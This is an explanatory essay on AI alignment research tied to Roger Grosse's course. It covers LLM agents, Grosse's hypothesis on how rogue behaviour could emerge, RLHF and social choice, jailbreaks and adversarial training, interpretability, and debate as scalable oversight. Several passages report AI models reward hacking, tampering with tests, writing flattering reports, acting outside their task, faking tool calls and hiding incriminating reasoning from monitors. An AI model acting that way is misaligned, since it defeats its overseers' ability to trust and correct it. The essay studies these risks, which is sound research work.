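Finally, Grosse noted that LLMs do no directed information acquisition. In pretraining, a model predicts whatever text comes next and cannot run an experiment to get information it needs. This separates LLMs from AIXI more than from universal induction, which also does not choose its data. Of the differences Grosse noted, this one has changed most obviously, since LLM agents now search, run code, and use the results to decide what to try next. However, most of what they learn stays in the context window, and the weights do not change until developers train the model again.

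### Agents since the course

In early 2024, Grosse wrote that LLMs were really good compressors but that "(fortunately)" sequential decision-making algorithms were not yet good enough to build an AIXI-like agent. The time horizon, a measure that METR popularised, is one way to check whether that still holds. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks and find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. GPT-4, the leading public model when the course began, had a time horizon of minutes. By late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pachocki writes that they also operate graphical interfaces, collaborate with one another and carry out research projects.

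Developers built these agents by taking a compressor and training it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, rather than by building anything like AIXI's search through every possible future. To teach a model to use a desktop computer, as Raschka explains, they give it a task and a screenshot, carry out the mouse and keyboard actions it predicts, return a new screenshot, and use success or failure as the training signal. This is fairly close to the bet that Grosse attributed to early DeepMind, except that the model learns to act well instead of planning explicitly. Grosse's "not yet" is out of date about what agents can do. It still holds for AIXI's method, so arguments that depend on an agent comparing all available futures don't automatically apply to these agents.

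### "On the origin of rogue AI"

Grosse discussed this gap in a talk at Toronto on 16 October 2024. According to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2024), classical arguments for catastrophic risk assume idealized long-horizon planners, which seem to have little in common with LLMs. He proposed another way that an LLM, or an agent built on one, could come to carry out a malign plan that no human intended.

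He argued that pretraining makes complex behaviours more compressible. An untrained network would need an enormous amount of specification to deceive an inspector, but one trained on thousands of stories about deception would need very little. For example, blind trial and error needs about a trillion attempts to find a behaviour that takes 40 bits to specify, but only about a thousand to find one that takes 10 bits.

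The second step concerns evolutionary search, meaning any process that varies behaviour and keeps what scores well. Biologists picture such a search as a walk across a fitness landscape, where height represents success. On a rugged landscape, nearly every small change ruins a complex behaviour, so the first steps towards it earn no reward. Grosse claimed that pretraining smooths the landscape. A pretrained model can already produce a slightly flattering report or tamper with a single test, and if each version scores a little better than the last, selection can build on these behaviours.

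He suggested that such searches could lead to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), consequentialism (choosing actions by their results) and punishment. The abstract doesn't explain the last, but in evolutionary theory it usually means harming those who break a rule, even when this also harms the punisher. An agent with all three tendencies would behave somewhat like the classical planner without anyone designing it to. If Grosse's hypothesis is correct, continued scaling would create risks that had previously existed only in philosophical thought experiments.

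Some later observations fit it. Pachocki writes that a model with generally "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them to reach a goal if its training rewards very hard objectives strongly enough, and that a recent cybersecurity incident was probably an example. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took actions outside their task, though they did not try to manipulate people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, adds that they faked calls to software tools. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a competing explanation for such behaviour. Models that learn to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, which later training may amplify. On this account, selection strengthens motives that were there from the start, and the smoothness of the landscape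 matters less.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If better pretraining only made bad tendencies easier to find, Astra should have received more flags. But it presumably also makes honesty and restraint more compressible, and OpenAI had changed both its pretraining data and its grading to favour them. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so monitors may have missed some cases.

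None of this isolates the mechanism Grosse proposed. To isolate it, researchers could take several pretrained models that differ mainly in their loss, give them identical reinforcement learning with an exploitable flaw in the reward, and record how soon each one learns to exploit it. If Grosse's hypothesis is right, the models with lower loss, which are better compressors, should exploit the flaw sooner, even after accounting for their greater skill at the task itself.

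## Safety techniques for large language models

If Grosse's hypothesis about rogue AI is right, the reward matters a great deal, because selection builds on whatever scores well. A computer can often check code that a model writes, but no program can check whether an answer is tactful or gives sound advice, so developers fit a reward to people's judgements instead. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of five topics in Grosse's outline for the second half of the course. The others are social choice theory, robust harmlessness, mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight. The outline gives no readings for them, and much of the evidence appeared after the term ended.

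### Learning a reward from comparisons

People are better at recognising a good answer than at defining one. In RLHF, annotators therefore see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, usually an LLM altered to output a number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard method from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability

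σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r is the reward. Developers choose r to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimizing the sum over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31, so mistakes have the largest effect on training. When annotators split 70–30 over a pair, the gap that minimizes the average loss is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 70% but increase it by more on the 30%.

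Next, developers train the LLM itself to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀),

averaged over prompts x. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and KL measures how far the probabilities of their answers have drifted apart. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and may be badly wrong about strange ones. Without it, training would favour answers that score well only because of those errors.

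The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives a polite answer 10% of the time and a curt one 90% of the time, and the polite answer scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the polite answer's probability rises to 45%, and with β = 3 it rises to 98%. A high β therefore makes the solution depend heavily on the reward model, so small errors in the reward can have large effects on behaviour.

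### One reward for many people

When annotators split 70–30 between two answers, every annotator may have been slightly unsure, or 70% may have firmly preferred one answer and 30% the other. The fitted reward is the same in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that RLHF treats such disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. If people really do disagree, fitting one reward amounts to holding a vote, and the developers may not know which voting rule they are using.

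*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identified the rule as the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs of answers that come up equally often.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. In pairwise votes, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The Borda count gives an answer 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Per 100 voters, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40, so the fitted reward is highest for B.

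To see why, set the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward to zero. This gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y preferred to z),

where both sums run over the other answers z. Each answer's predicted wins must therefore add up to its actual wins, which are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. These are the Borda scores divided by 100. An answer with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards must come out in Borda order. With A's reward set at 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The totals are right, but the individual predictions are not.

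| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| Prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

B may still be the better choice, because no annotator ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and its critics usually complain that it rewards bland compromises.

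The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If C appears as a candidate less than half as often as A and B, A gets the highest reward instead. Adding near-copies of C helps B, and LLMs easily produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody has to decide what counts as close. Voters can also manipulate the result. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score drops below 120 and A wins.

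Routine decisions about the data can change which rule RLHF follows. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. RLHF then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), and A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison, and another that developers can restore this property by reweighting the loss. The Borda result therefore holds for one way of collecting and using comparisons, but it doesn't cover all of RLHF.

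A more radical option, Nash learning from human feedback, does not rely on a single reward function. It seeks a model whose answers are as likely as possible to be preferred to those of the strongest rival model. In the example it would choose A, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that it always finds an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, if one exists. Sometimes none does, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Nash learning then randomizes among the answers instead of arbitrarily picking one as the winner.

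None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose leaving it out has a utility of 1 for each of those users, who make up 80% of the total, and −10 for each of the other 20%. The average utility is −1.2, but the comparisons show only that 80% of users prefer to leave the grant out, so every method above would do so. This seems a more serious problem than the choice between Borda and majority rule, because no other way of counting the same votes can solve it.

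Better questions might reveal more about how people's preferences differ. With one comparison per person, developers can't tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between two hostile camps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of voter, under fairly mild conditions. How long people take to choose also gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

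### Robust harmlessness

Pooling can also mix comparisons made under different instructions. In one dataset from Anthropic, some comparisons record which answer people found more helpful, and others record which they found less harmful. A reward model trained on both is not given the instruction behind each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite a finding by Wei and colleagues (2023) that many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its rules) work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness.

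Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Suppose a dangerous but useful answer scores +4 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, while a polite refusal scores −0.5 on both. The dangerous answer has the better average, 0 against −0.5, but a cautious developer can compare the lower ends of the ranges and prefer the refusal. In the experiments, using the lower end greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured jailbroken answers. The experiments tested the preference model, however, and a chatbot trained on its scores could still have weaknesses of its own.

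RLHF has a deeper difficulty because it maximizes an average score over prompts, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works. A model might refuse every harmful request except those in some odd style that makes up one in a million training prompts. Refusing those too would hardly raise its average score, so training barely corrects the flaw. An attacker who discovers the style can use it every time.

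The drift penalty adds to the problem, because under the ideal solution every answer the original model could give keeps a nonzero probability. With β = 3 and a refusal that scores 2 points higher, training multiplies the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by about 400. If the two were equally likely before, the harmful answer now appears about once in 400 attempts. But if a prompt makes the original model 400 times as likely to give the harmful answer as the refusal, and the reward gap stays the same, the two are about equally likely after training.

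Adversarial training aims at the worst case instead. For a set S of possible prompts, the developers try to find weights θ that achieve

min(θ) max(x in S) L(θ, x),

where L is the loss from a harmful answer. In practice, people or other models search for prompts that defeat the current version, the developers train on what they find, and the search starts again. This fixes the failures that somebody has found, but nobody can search through all possible text. It can also go too far, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly harmless and no use to anyone.

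Developers often add separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Attackers look for requests that get past both, so the filters' errors on those requests are not independent. If they were, two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would together miss only one in 10,000.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that developers try. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look inside the network. Grosse had stressed how hard it is to locate a concept in an agent like AIXI, whose world model has no variable labelled "person". An LLM at least has a definite set of weights and activations to search.

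Induction heads, one of the clearer successes of interpretability research, are components of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If "Roger Grosse" appeared earlier in a text and "Roger" appears again, they raise the probability that "Grosse" comes next. They form at the point in training when the network suddenly gets better at learning from its context, and they may be the main source of that ability. The evidence for this is causal in small networks made only of attention layers, but correlational in larger networks.

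According to the timeline in Zhong's (2026) lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization, induction heads*, researchers began to treat individual neurons as specialised features in 2020. But many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and by 2022–2023 the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many of them.

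A network with two neurons can store three concepts this way:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying the neurons' activities by the entries in each row and adding the products within that row shows which concept is present, because the right row gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel and both neurons read 0, so the arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

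Dictionary learning, the popular answer when Grosse taught the course, tries to recover the rows of such a table without knowing the concepts beforehand. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to write each activity pattern h as

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction like a row of the table, and fᵢ ≥ 0 measures how active it is. The training loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus λΣfᵢ, a penalty that leaves most of the fᵢ at zero for any given text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

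Some neurons may be easier to interpret than they look, because their positive and negative activity can mean different things. In the table, neuron 2 responds to both chemistry and football, but its activity is positive only for chemistry and negative only for football. Neuron 1's negative activity still mixes two concepts.

The surrounding text may show which of neuron 1's concepts is present. Superposition works only if the concepts rarely occur together, so the neuron should seldom contribute to two of them at once.

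Where researchers can read neurons in this way, they don't need the dictionary, which is itself a large learned model with its own errors. They still have to trace how thousands of neurons combine to produce a decision. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists scale among the field's main challenges and warns that understanding networks better could help people make them more capable.

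### Scalable oversight and debate

All the training methods above need someone who can recognise a bad answer. Michael observes in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that recognising one becomes difficult when a model writes a long report on an experiment its users don't understand. Scalable oversight methods are meant for such cases.

In debate, the best-known proposal, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a specific criticism is easier to judge than the whole answer. Suppose the models disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they give the same value, their disagreement starts in the second half, and otherwise it starts in the first. After 20 rounds of halving, one step remains, which the judge can check by hand. A model therefore does better by telling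 the truth if its opponent can expose a lie this way. Questions about public policy don't divide so neatly into steps, so experiments are needed to find out whether debate helps with them.

A few months after the course, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large comparison of debate with two other methods in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker LLMs as stand-ins for human judges. The other methods were direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, and consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Debate also beat direct answering when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

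The victory over consultancy is less impressive than it sounds, because a randomly assigned consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also object to the use of judge accuracy as the measure. A judge who simply believed whatever Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue would have been right on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, but would have provided no oversight at all. They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

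log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the judge's confidence in the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the judge's confidence in the false answer after a model has argued for that. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 the difference is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, it is 0.

In their experiment, debate performed best on a version of this measure. Consultancy did worse than the judge alone, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead. Their simplified version of RLHF, a single argument with no opponent, did no better than the judge alone. More rounds of debate made no significant difference, though the problems may have been too easy for extra rounds to matter. The experiment used only 100 questions and one judge, GPT-4o mini, so it is better evidence for the measure than for debate.

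Debate may help human judges more than it helps the LLMs that stand in for them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker LLMs showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some became less accurate. If this holds more widely, experiments like that of Kenton and colleagues could underestimate how much debate helps people. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but with a p-value of 1.0, that result has no statistical support.

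Other recent work is more favourable to weak LLM judges, including *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests whether debate improves their labels for training a stronger model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify, and reports an average improvement of 12.9% in judge accuracy. This keeps the most attractive part of debate, the search for a checkable step, and relies less on the judge to see through misleading rhetoric. However, it depends on the models cooperating honestly, which is much easier to arrange in an experiment than with a model that is trying to deceive the judge.

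*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025). In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the model they supervised became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate when the gap between overseer and model was fixed in Elo rating, the measure of ability used in chess.
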